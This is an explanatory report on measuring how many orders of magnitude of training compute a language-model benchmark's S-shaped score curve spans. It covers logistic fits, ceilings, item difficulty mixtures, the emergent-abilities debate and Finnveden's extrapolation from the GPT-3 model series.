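# How Much Training Compute Separates Low from Near-Saturated Benchmark Scores

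## The question and how the width of a benchmark's rise is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as 6 FLOP times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Because these numbers are so large, researchers count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs more compute is 10,000 times as much.

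Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. It accounts for the fact that better algorithms get more out of each operation. For example, if one FLOP in 2025 can do what took ten in 2020, each 2025 FLOP counts as ten when 2020 is the base year.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems ("items") on which researchers score models, usually by the share of items a model gets right. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the score tends to follow an S-curve, staying near the guessing level at first, then climbing, then leveling off. One would expect this shape when some items are harder than others. How many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute does the climb take, and how far apart in compute are the climbs of different benchmarks?

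Forecasters of automation ask this question because it bears on what Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, called the effective FLOP gap. This is the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, compared with AI that can readily perform only 20 percent of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. For a given rate of growth in effective compute, a larger gap means more years between partial and full automation. Nobody can observe the gap directly. Davidson's best guess was about 4 orders of magnitude, based partly on how much sooner language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks than others.

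### Correcting for guesswork

A model that answers at random gets about 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test and close to nothing on a test with free-form numerical answers. Comparing raw scores across the two would be misleading, so researchers rescale:

chance-corrected score = (score − chance level) / (best possible score − chance level)

A raw score of 40 percent on the four-option test becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2, which means the model is a fifth of the way from random guessing to a perfect score.

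Both ends of this scale are estimates, so two works can give the same model different corrected scores on the same test. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) estimated the chance level for multiple-choice tasks by training ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and averaging their scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 forecast based on the results of the language model GPT-3, put the best possible score about 5 percent above the human score where a human score existed.

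### The logistic curve

The standard choice for the S is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so a step of 1 in x is one OOM. The floor is the score at very low compute, and the ceiling is the score the curve approaches at very high compute. The midpoint m is the value of x at which the curve is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and the slope b sets how fast it climbs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve of the same form to thousands of released models, but used the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute rather than the average.

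To see what b means, let p be the share of the rise that the curve has completed, so that p = 0 at the floor and p = 1 at the ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(x − m)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the completed part of the rise and the remaining part. Each OOM of compute adds b to the log-odds. With b = 1.1, the odds roughly triple per OOM, since exp(1.1) is about 3. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where it climbs by b/4 of the full rise per OOM, or about 27 percent for b = 1.1.

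Solving for x gives x = m + ln(p / (1 − p)) / b. The logarithm is ln 9, or 2.20, at p = 0.9 and −2.20 at p = 0.1, so the width of the curve from 10 to 90 percent of its rise is 4.39/b OOMs. Using limits other than 10 and 90 percent changes only the constant 4.39.

| Part of the rise | Width in OOMs | Width if b = 1.1 | As a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 90 percent | 4.39/b | 4.0 | 10,000 |
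| 5 to 95 percent | 5.89/b | 5.4 | 230,000 |
| 1 to 99 percent | 9.19/b | 8.4 | 230 million |

So the same curve can span about 4 OOMs or more than 8, depending on which scores count as low and nearly saturated. The tails take a lot of compute. With b = 1.1, going from 90 to 99 percent of the rise takes 2.2 OOMs, slightly more than going from 50 to 90.

Benchmarks are also least accurate in those tails. On a test with 200 items, a model whose true success rate is 90 percent will usually score anywhere from 86 to 94 by chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) accordingly defines saturation without a fixed percentage. It considers a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, also rejects a raw score threshold as a universal criterion. Hardly any benchmark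 can distinguish 97 percent from 99, so a 1-to-99 width depends mostly on the fitted formula. The limits of 10 and 90 percent are a convention too, but they stay mostly within the range where data can test the curve. From here on, "width" without qualification means the width from 10 to 90 percent.

Researchers who study perception faced the same problem decades earlier, because the rate at which people detect a faint light or sound also follows an S-shaped curve as the stimulus gets stronger. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) describes such curves by their midpoint and width (there measured from 5 to 95 percent) rather than their slope. Width is in the same units as the midpoint and keeps its meaning when a different formula is used for the curve.

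That second advantage matters for language models, where formulas vary. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write the rise as 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B), using compute C itself instead of its logarithm. The curve is the same logistic, but B equals b divided by ln 10, so the width is 1.91/B. A value of 1.1 for B therefore means a width of 1.7 OOMs, whereas the same value for b means 4. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* uses a lopsided S-curve, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute with exponent α. Its 10-to-90 width is 1.34/α. Because b, B and α are defined differently, only the widths can be compared directly.

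### Width and midpoint spread

Width is the compute between a poor score and a good one on a single benchmark, with the same set of items. Midpoint spread is the number of OOMs between the lowest and highest midpoints in a collection of benchmarks. The two can vary independently. For example, ten benchmarks could each take 4 OOMs to climb and all rise over the same range of compute, or each take 1 OOM and start 3 OOMs apart.

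People often blur them by asking when benchmarks "get solved". A curve reaches 90 percent of its rise at x = m + 2.20/b, which depends on the slope as well as the midpoint. Take three invented benchmarks, with compute given as the base-10 logarithm of FLOP:

| Benchmark | Midpoint | Slope | Reaches 10 percent at | Reaches 90 percent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 2.2 | 22 | 24 |
| B | 24 | 1.1 | 22 | 26 |
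| C | 25 | 0.73 | 22 | 28 |

The midpoint spread is 2 OOMs. A and C reach 10 percent with the same compute, but C needs 4 OOMs more than A, or 10,000 times as much, to reach 90 percent. Someone tracking only solved benchmarks would therefore conclude that C is much harder than A, while the first signs of progress would suggest they are equally hard.

In general, the gap at 90 percent is the difference in midpoints plus 2.20 × (1/b_C − 1/b_A). For A and C, the second term contributes 2 of the 4 OOMs. This term can also be negative. If A and C swapped slopes but kept their midpoints, all three benchmarks would reach 90 percent at 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap at 90 percent equals the midpoint spread only when the slopes are equal.

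People sometimes also discuss the compute between the first benchmark's low score and the last benchmark's high score. For A and C, this is 6 OOMs, from 22 to 28. When the slopes are equal, it is the width of one benchmark's rise plus the spread between the midpoints. The effective FLOP gap compares AI that can do some tasks with AI that can do all of them, so its closer analogue is the distance between tasks, which the width of a single benchmark does not measure.

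### Fixed and free ceilings

The width depends on whether the person fitting the curve sets the ceiling at 100 percent or estimates it from the data.

Suppose five models, one OOM apart from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, score 4, 15, 40, 65 and 76 percent on a benchmark where guessing earns nothing. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 percent, a midpoint of 24 and a slope of 1.5 passes through all five points, and its width is 2.9 OOMs. Fixing the ceiling at 100 percent and fitting a straight line to the log-odds gives a different curve, which can fit the slowdown at the top only by being shallower everywhere. The slope drops to 1.1, the midpoint moves up to 24.6, and the width grows to nearly 4 OOMs. Extrapolated, this curve reaches 90 percent at about 10^26.6 FLOP, a score above the first curve's ceiling.

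The ceiling is likely to be below 100 percent because some items have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording, which more compute can't fix. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of hard Korean-language questions, reports that above about 80 percent, the remaining errors often come from faults in the questions and their labels. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also cites benchmark errors as a reason for a lower plateau, but lets its curves run from 0 to 100 percent for simplicity. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) fits accuracy against a model's prediction error on the task. It nominally leaves the ceiling free, but adds an artificial data point with zero error and perfect accuracy, which pulls the ceiling towards 100 percent.

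An example from perception research shows how much a fixed ceiling can distort a fitted curve. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill fitted a curve to an observer's answers in six blocks of about 50 trials, with a perfect score in the last block. They then supposed that the observer blinked and got one trial in that block wrong. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, this single miss cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, which nearly doubles the width. With a free ceiling, the slope barely changed, to 1.062. They concede that the example is somewhat extreme, and it depends on maximum-likelihood fitting, which heavily penalises a miss where the curve predicts near-certain success. Least-squares fitting, which Ho and colleagues use, is less sensitive to such misses, but the error is in the same direction. A mislabelled benchmark item affects a strong model's score much as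 a blink affects a good observer's.

Letting the ceiling vary does not solve the problem when the data stop too early. Without its two largest models, the invented example has scores of 4, 15 and 40 percent. The curve with a ceiling of 80 still fits these scores, but a curve with a ceiling of 100, a slope of 1.4 and a midpoint of 24.3 also fits them to within about half a percentage point. The two curves have widths of 2.9 and 3.2 OOMs, and they predict scores of 76 and 92 percent at 10²⁶ FLOP. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting such curves, illustrates the same problem with a family of curves that have different midpoints, slopes and ceilings but fit one dataset about equally well. Wichmann and Hill compromised by letting the ceiling vary only between 94 and 100 percent. That range works for attentive human observers but is harder to justify for a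 language benchmark with an unknown share of faulty items.

Data from the flat bottom of the curve make the fit less reliable, even with the ceiling fixed. Ho and colleagues suspect this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet scored well.

Work on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers, shows how much of a curve must be observed to estimate its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues followed one such run to 100,000 hours of processor time, where its success rate levelled off near 65 percent. They fitted two curves with free ceilings to the first half of the run. The logistic curve put the ceiling at 64.5 percent and the power law put it at 100 percent, so the estimate depends on the form of the curve as well as on whether the ceiling is free. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026)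 found that a logistic-type curve and a straight line in log compute both fit the observed range well, although a straight line has no ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated ceilings only for its 20-million-parameter models, because only those runs had begun to level off. It estimates that pinning down the ceiling for the larger models would take about another OOM of reinforcement-learning compute per run.

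## Theory: why scores follow an S-curve and what sets its width

### From training loss to a score

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. Average loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. The part above the floor falls smoothly with training compute, roughly as a power law rather than an S-curve, so each additional OOM of compute cuts it by about the same percentage.

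The S appears when loss turns into probability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set out the steps for a model's number of parameters, and they work the same way for compute C. Suppose the loss on the right answer to a question is A/C^α. Then

probability of the right answer = exp(−A/C^α)

While the loss is high, even a large reduction barely raises the probability. Cutting the loss from 8 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.03 to 0.25 percent. Cutting it from 2 to 1 raises the probability from 14 to 37 percent, but near the top, going from 0.1 to 0.05 adds only about 5 percentage points. Because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, the power law becomes the lopsided S-curve mentioned earlier, with a width of 1.34/α.

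The exponent α must be measured on the benchmark's own answers rather than on general text. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the average loss of six models from Pythia, an open series of language models, fell with the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083. Using that as α would make the rise 16 OOMs of parameters wide, while a model with a million parameters and one with a trillion are only 6 OOMs apart. Average loss is a poor guide because it mixes many very easy tokens with a minority of hard ones that supply most of the loss. The loss must fall much faster on questions that models do learn to answer.

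Accuracy also depends on the wrong options, because in the usual multiple-choice test a model gets a point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on each question tracked training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40 percent when they rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, and fell further when they marked answers simply right or wrong. The correlation weakens because a model can assign more probability to the right answer while its probability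 for a plausible wrong answer rises even more.

So loss and score are only loosely related. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, was close to linear in loss only 39 percent of the time.

When answers are marked right or wrong, a single question tends to switch from wrong to right at some level of compute, so its score looks more like a step than an S-curve. The smooth rise of a whole benchmark must then come largely from different questions switching at different levels.

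### A benchmark as a mixture of items

If each item has its own logistic curve, with midpoint mᵢ and slope bᵢ, the benchmark's chance-corrected score is their average:

score(x) = (1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−bᵢ(x − mᵢ)))

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) fit a formula of this kind, borrowed from item response theory. This theory is used in school and aptitude testing to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Their data cover 6,612 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so difficulty can be read as a position on the compute axis. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar linear relationship within each of a dozen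 model families, using a measure of general ability drawn from eight benchmarks.

A curve that climbs from 0 to 1 has the same mathematical form as a cumulative probability distribution, so it has a standard deviation, measured here in OOMs. For a logistic curve, the standard deviation is 0.413 times the width. The benchmark's curve is the average of its items' curves. When all items have the same slope, its variance is the variance of one item's curve plus the variance of the items' midpoints.

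Suppose each item is 2 OOMs wide and the midpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. One item's standard deviation is 0.83, so the total variance is 0.68 + 2.25 = 2.93 and the benchmark's standard deviation is 1.71. Dividing by 0.413, which assumes the averaged curve is exactly logistic, gives a width of 4.1 OOMs. If the midpoints follow a bell curve, the width is 4.4, so a fair figure is about 4.2, roughly twice the width of a single item.

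If models learned every item all at once, this width would shrink by only about half an order of magnitude. A broad benchmark would therefore still climb slowly, so a slow climb is not evidence that models learn each item slowly. Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as a measure of how much its tasks differ in difficulty, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of item difficulties.

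Truong and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.55 on ARC Challenge but only 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. These figures are in units of ability rather than OOMs. When they estimated each model's ability from the easier set ARC Easy alone, their formula predicted the curve on ARC Challenge well. However, they found no usable trend on BoolQ and two other benchmarks, and all the models had at most a billion parameters.

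Items may have different midpoints because they depend on skills that models learn at different stages. Michaud and colleagues suggest that models learn discrete skills, which they call quanta, in order of how often each helps to predict text. In their theory, a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as many training steps to learn. It also needs a larger model, because more common skills fill the available capacity first. If both limits apply and the scaling exponent is 0.083, as they measured, each factor of ten in rarity adds about 1.9 OOMs of compute. A midpoint spread of 1.5 OOMs would then require skill frequencies that typically differ by a factor of only about 6.

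The mechanism appeared in small networks trained on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, at a different point for each, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. On real text, the loss for some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more recent work that grouped examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the average loss. So models probably don't learn real items in perfect steps, but they learn some more abruptly than others.

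Some items don't fit the model. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each question 20 times. They flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain, using a threshold at which chance alone should flag about 5 percent at most. They flagged 8 percent of questions on the mathematics benchmark MATH, 32 percent on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and 56 percent on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Some flagged questions had faulty answers or scoring. A benchmark's average score can rise smoothly even when scores on many of its items do not, but a list of item midpoints would be misleading, especially for GPQA.

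### Tasks with many steps

Many tasks require a model to get every step in a series right. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. A model that is 90 percent reliable at each step completes the task 35 percent of the time, and one that is 99 percent reliable completes it 90 percent of the time.

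If each step of a ten-step task has a success rate p that follows a logistic curve 4 OOMs wide, then b = 1.1. The whole task reaches 10 percent success when p is 79.4 percent, 50 percent when p is 93.3 percent, and 90 percent when p is 98.95 percent. Putting these values of p into x = m + ln(p / (1 − p)) / b gives 1.23, 2.40 and 4.14 OOMs above m, the midpoint of the single-step curve. The ten-step curve is therefore 4.14 − 1.23 = 2.9 OOMs wide, and its midpoint is 2.4 OOMs higher than that of the single step.

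Whether the curve narrows depends on the formula for a single step. With the lopsided curve exp(−A/C^α), raising the probability to the tenth power multiplies A by ten, which shifts the curve along the compute axis by 1/α orders of magnitude without changing its shape.

| Number of steps | Width, logistic step | Midpoint moves up by | Width, lopsided step | Midpoint moves up by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
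| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Even in the logistic case, the width never drops below 2.8 OOMs, however many steps there are. Extra steps mostly delay the rise. A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks will therefore have widely scattered item midpoints, and a wide curve, even if all the steps are equally hard.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that it is false for the tokens of an answer. If a model corrects its mistakes, the delay will be shorter than the table shows. If a single ability determines every step, so that the model gets all ten right or all ten wrong, there is no delay.

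### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did not jump until 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP clearly did better.

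Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that a score can hide steady improvement if an answer counts only when every digit is right. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring could be only part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

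Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took the objection further, arguing that the jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric, and partly from testing small models on too few questions. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point only if the correct option had the highest probability. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under the second metric, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

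The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the dispute in roughly these terms. But some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, against training loss instead of compute. Performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level, whether the metric was accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to discontinuities that remain in modular arithmetic, French-to-English translation and several other tasks. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models trained on algorithmic problems gradually built up internal features that did not affect their answers, then mastered the task suddenly.

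Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer another explanation of the S-curve on multiple-choice tests. They ran 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell, and rose again. The overall score stayed flat while the two trends ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. It took off roughly when performance on the easy questions began its second rise. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five BIG-Bench tasks.

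One of the hard questions suggests why performance might get worse at first. It asks in which direction heat does not flow, and small models tended to choose the direction in which it does. They had learned enough physics to know how heat flows, but they didn't take account of the "not".

Wu and Lo sorted the questions using the scores of the same small models whose trends they then plotted, so chance may exaggerate the contrast between the groups. They also judged by eye where the jump began. Still, they were able to forecast the later rise on three datasets by fitting the easy and hard groups separately, using only models from before the jump, even though those models' total scores were flat.

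Ruan and colleagues use a different method to challenge the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, too few to tell a jump from a steep slope, so they combined dozens of models from many families by expressing each model's ability as an equivalent amount of compute. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-curve, which they could predict using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B.

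As Wei and colleagues argued, a score can sit near chance for several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rise quickly, and the flat part alone gives little warning of the rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were also right that many such jumps, perhaps most, disappear under a finer metric, though calling them a "mirage" in general is too strong. The original score still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum gets little from four right digits out of five.

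The dispute has limited bearing on the width of a benchmark's rise, because performance need only have risen above chance for an ability to count as emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, the "jump" took the largest model in DeepMind's Gopher family to a little more than 20 percentage points above chance. Reaching near-saturation from there could still take several OOMs of training compute.

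### When the bottom of the curve does not predict the top

A logistic curve is symmetric, so its early rise fixes how it will approach the ceiling. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula without this property. It joins several power laws smoothly at points they call breaks. With one break, and a flat stretch of guessing before it, the error rate is

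error = a + g × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

Here a is the error that no amount of compute removes, g is the gap between a and the error from guessing, d is the compute at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual the break is. Well before the break, the improvement grows in proportion to C^(1/f). Well after it, the error above a shrinks in proportion to C^(−c). If c = 1/f, this is exactly the logistic curve. Fitting a logistic curve therefore means assuming that the two exponents are equal, which the early data cannot confirm.

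That assumption can matter a lot. A logistic curve 4 OOMs wide takes 2 OOMs to go from 10 to 50 percent of its rise and another 2 to go from 50 to 90 percent. Halving c, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the first part to 2.3 OOMs, which would be hard to distinguish from 2 in noisy data, but it lengthens the second to 3.2.

Caballero and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to results from smaller training datasets and predicting results from larger ones. It beat four rival formulas on 15 of 20 language tasks and 50 of 72 vision tasks. One rival, which includes the logistic curve as a special case, came first on none of the language tasks and 14 percent of the vision tasks. This is evidence against assuming symmetry, although the language tests used the amount of training data rather than compute, and half of them predicted loss or translation error rather than benchmark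 scores.

One limit of the flexible formula is that, with enough breaks, it can fit any smooth curve. Caballero and colleagues also showed that a sharp break can be impossible to foresee. When they trained small models to add four-digit numbers, the break came at about 415 training examples, but they needed results from training on at least 720 examples to extrapolate correctly. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data from right up to the break.

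Published benchmark scores pose a more basic problem for forecasters because they are too few and too noisy to support a line through the last handful. One compromise is to fit a separate power law to the upper half of the rise, using only scores above about 50 percent. This allows for the possibility that early gains over random guessing reveal little about how scores approach the ceiling. It also leaves very little data on benchmarks that models have only begun to solve, where a forecast would be most useful.

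A formula with more parameters does not always predict better, either. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* compared the one-break formula with its own simpler, lopsided curve on twelve benchmarks, and each predicted six better. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the simpler curve and 2.5 for the one-break formula. But the largest test model was trained with only 6.7 times the compute of the largest model used for fitting, less than one OOM.

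The simpler curve is also asymmetric. If it is 4 OOMs wide, the score takes 1.6 OOMs to rise from 10 to 50 percent and 2.4 to rise from 50 to 90 percent. A forecaster who saw only the lower half and assumed symmetry would expect 90 percent about 0.9 OOMs too early, at roughly an eighth of the compute required.

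## Extrapolation from the GPT-3 model series

In 2020 OpenAI trained eight language models that differed mainly in size, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is usually called GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports how all eight scored on several dozen benchmarks. The models' training compute ranged from 2.25 × 10²⁰ to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.1 orders of magnitude.

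Later that year, Lukas Finnveden extended the trends to much larger models in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones he studied, but later estimates, including Davidson's estimate of the effective FLOP gap, drew on his graphs.

Finnveden used the few-shot results, where the prompt included solved examples of the task. He sorted the benchmarks into eleven categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and corrected the scores for chance. He guessed some of the maximum achievable scores, including 55 for translation on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale.

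He also gave each category equal weight in the overall average. OpenAI had averaged over individual benchmarks, and its curve rose sharply at the end because ten of them were arithmetic tests that only the largest model did well on. Equal weighting removed most of this acceleration, but it also meant that a single set of SAT analogy questions counted as much as SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tests.

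### From score to loss, and from loss to compute

Finnveden avoided plotting scores against model size because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The smallest model was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on only 1.7. The small models were so unusually good for their size that a trend through them would understate how much larger models gain when their training data grows too.

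Finnveden plotted scores against the logarithm of loss, then used scaling laws, which predict loss from model size, data or compute, to work out how much compute each level of loss would take. Since these laws are roughly power laws, scores that follow a straight line or S-curve when plotted against log loss follow the same shape against log compute. The method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained for a long time and the other is large and trained briefly. Finnveden expected individual benchmarks to deviate from this, but hoped the deviations would average out.

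Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published two relevant scaling laws. The first gives the lowest loss for a compute budget when data is unlimited. The second gives the loss of a model of a certain size after it has learned all it can from a certain amount of data. The laws contradict each other when extrapolated far enough, because a model must process each token at least once, and beyond about a trillion parameters that single pass takes more compute than the total the first law predicts. Finnveden therefore used the second law and assumed that very large models would go through their data once.

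This made the compute scale less accurate for smaller models. GPT-3 appeared on his graph at about a sixth of the compute OpenAI had used.

### Straight lines, sigmoids and three outliers

Most categories improved at similar rates, and their trends looked roughly linear over the observed range. Finnveden expected progress to slow near the top, so he thought straight lines would predict scores above 90 percent too early and considered sigmoids a more sensible median guess. However, the data were noisy and few points lay past the middle of the rise, so he could not estimate where each curve would bend. He fixed the sigmoids to run from 0 to 100 percent, and also fitted straight lines in case the linear trend continued to 80 or 90 percent. He thought the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

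Three categories, including arithmetic, did not fit a line at all. Brown and colleagues report that accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 1 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 9 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 94 percent for GPT-3. Results varied more on the scramble tasks, in which a model must restore a distorted word. GPT-3 removed stray punctuation from 67 percent of words, up from 27 percent for the next largest model, but no model could read even 1 percent of words spelled backwards. Finnveden suspected that such tasks are narrow and become easy once a model has learned the trick.

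ANLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or neither, was hard for a different reason. Its makers paid people to write questions that fooled a language model, trained a new model on those questions, and repeated the process for three rounds in all. The seven smaller models scored close to the guessing rate of 33 percent in every round. GPT-3 reached 40 percent on the third round, or 0.1 after chance correction, so it had only just begun to do better than guessing. Finnveden fitted no curve to ANLI, and only sigmoids to arithmetic and scramble.

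The published scores also allow rough estimates of width for individual benchmarks. The first four widths below come from fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the chance-corrected scores, using a ceiling of 100 percent and the models' actual training compute. The last comes directly from the jump between the two largest models.

| Benchmark | Task | Smallest model | GPT-3 | Approximate width in OOMs |
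|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 7.0 | 71.2 | 4.0 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 22.0 | 86.4 | 4.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choose what happens next | 33.5 | 79.3 | 4.7 |
| DROP | Answer questions on a text, often with arithmetic | 12.9 | 36.5 | 11 |
| Three-digit subtraction | Give the exact answer | 0.05 | 94.2 | 1.1 at most |

On the first three benchmarks, much of the rise in scores happens within the GPT-3 series, so the estimated widths of 4 to 5 OOMs are reasonably well supported. The estimate of 11 OOMs for DROP is mostly extrapolation, because GPT-3 had completed little more than a third of the rise.

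### The 2020 forecast

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores on these benchmarks were at least about 3 OOMs of compute beyond GPT-3. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times as much compute had been enough, but thought another factor of 100 after that might be. If developers simply scaled up the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not get there after 5 to 6 OOMs. At 2020 prices, 3 OOMs would have cost about $1 billion, and 5 to 6 would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. After weighing better software against possible data shortages, he lowered the estimate of 5 to 6 OOMs by perhaps one.

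These distances imply a very wide average curve. His average sigmoid reached 90 percent at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and GPT-3's average over the eleven categories was roughly 0.5. If GPT-3 marks the midpoint, the upper half of the rise spans 4.5 OOMs measured from its actual compute, or 5.3 measured from its position on the graph. Doubling these figures gives a width of 9 to 11 OOMs. This estimate is rough because the fitted curve may not pass through GPT-3's score.

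That is about twice the width of the TriviaQA or HellaSwag curve. The difference comes partly from the scaling law and partly from averaging categories whose midpoints lie far apart, which widens a curve just as mixing easy and hard items does.

### PaLM and the change of scaling law

The first test came from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google did not report a comparable loss, so Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, estimated PaLM's position from its size and data. Its average score was on the trend he had fitted to GPT-3 alone. It did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, worse on question answering and two other categories, and about as predicted on common sense and reading comprehension. He gave the match little importance because the average depended on arbitrary weights. PaLM had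 also benefited from two years of algorithmic improvements, so he thought it was probably a little below trend.

By then, Kaplan and colleagues' laws were out of date. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had shown that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. In their scaling law, named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate it, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.5, rather than 0.73 as in Kaplan's law, so model size and data grow in proportion. A developer who follows the Chinchilla law reaches the same loss with less compute.

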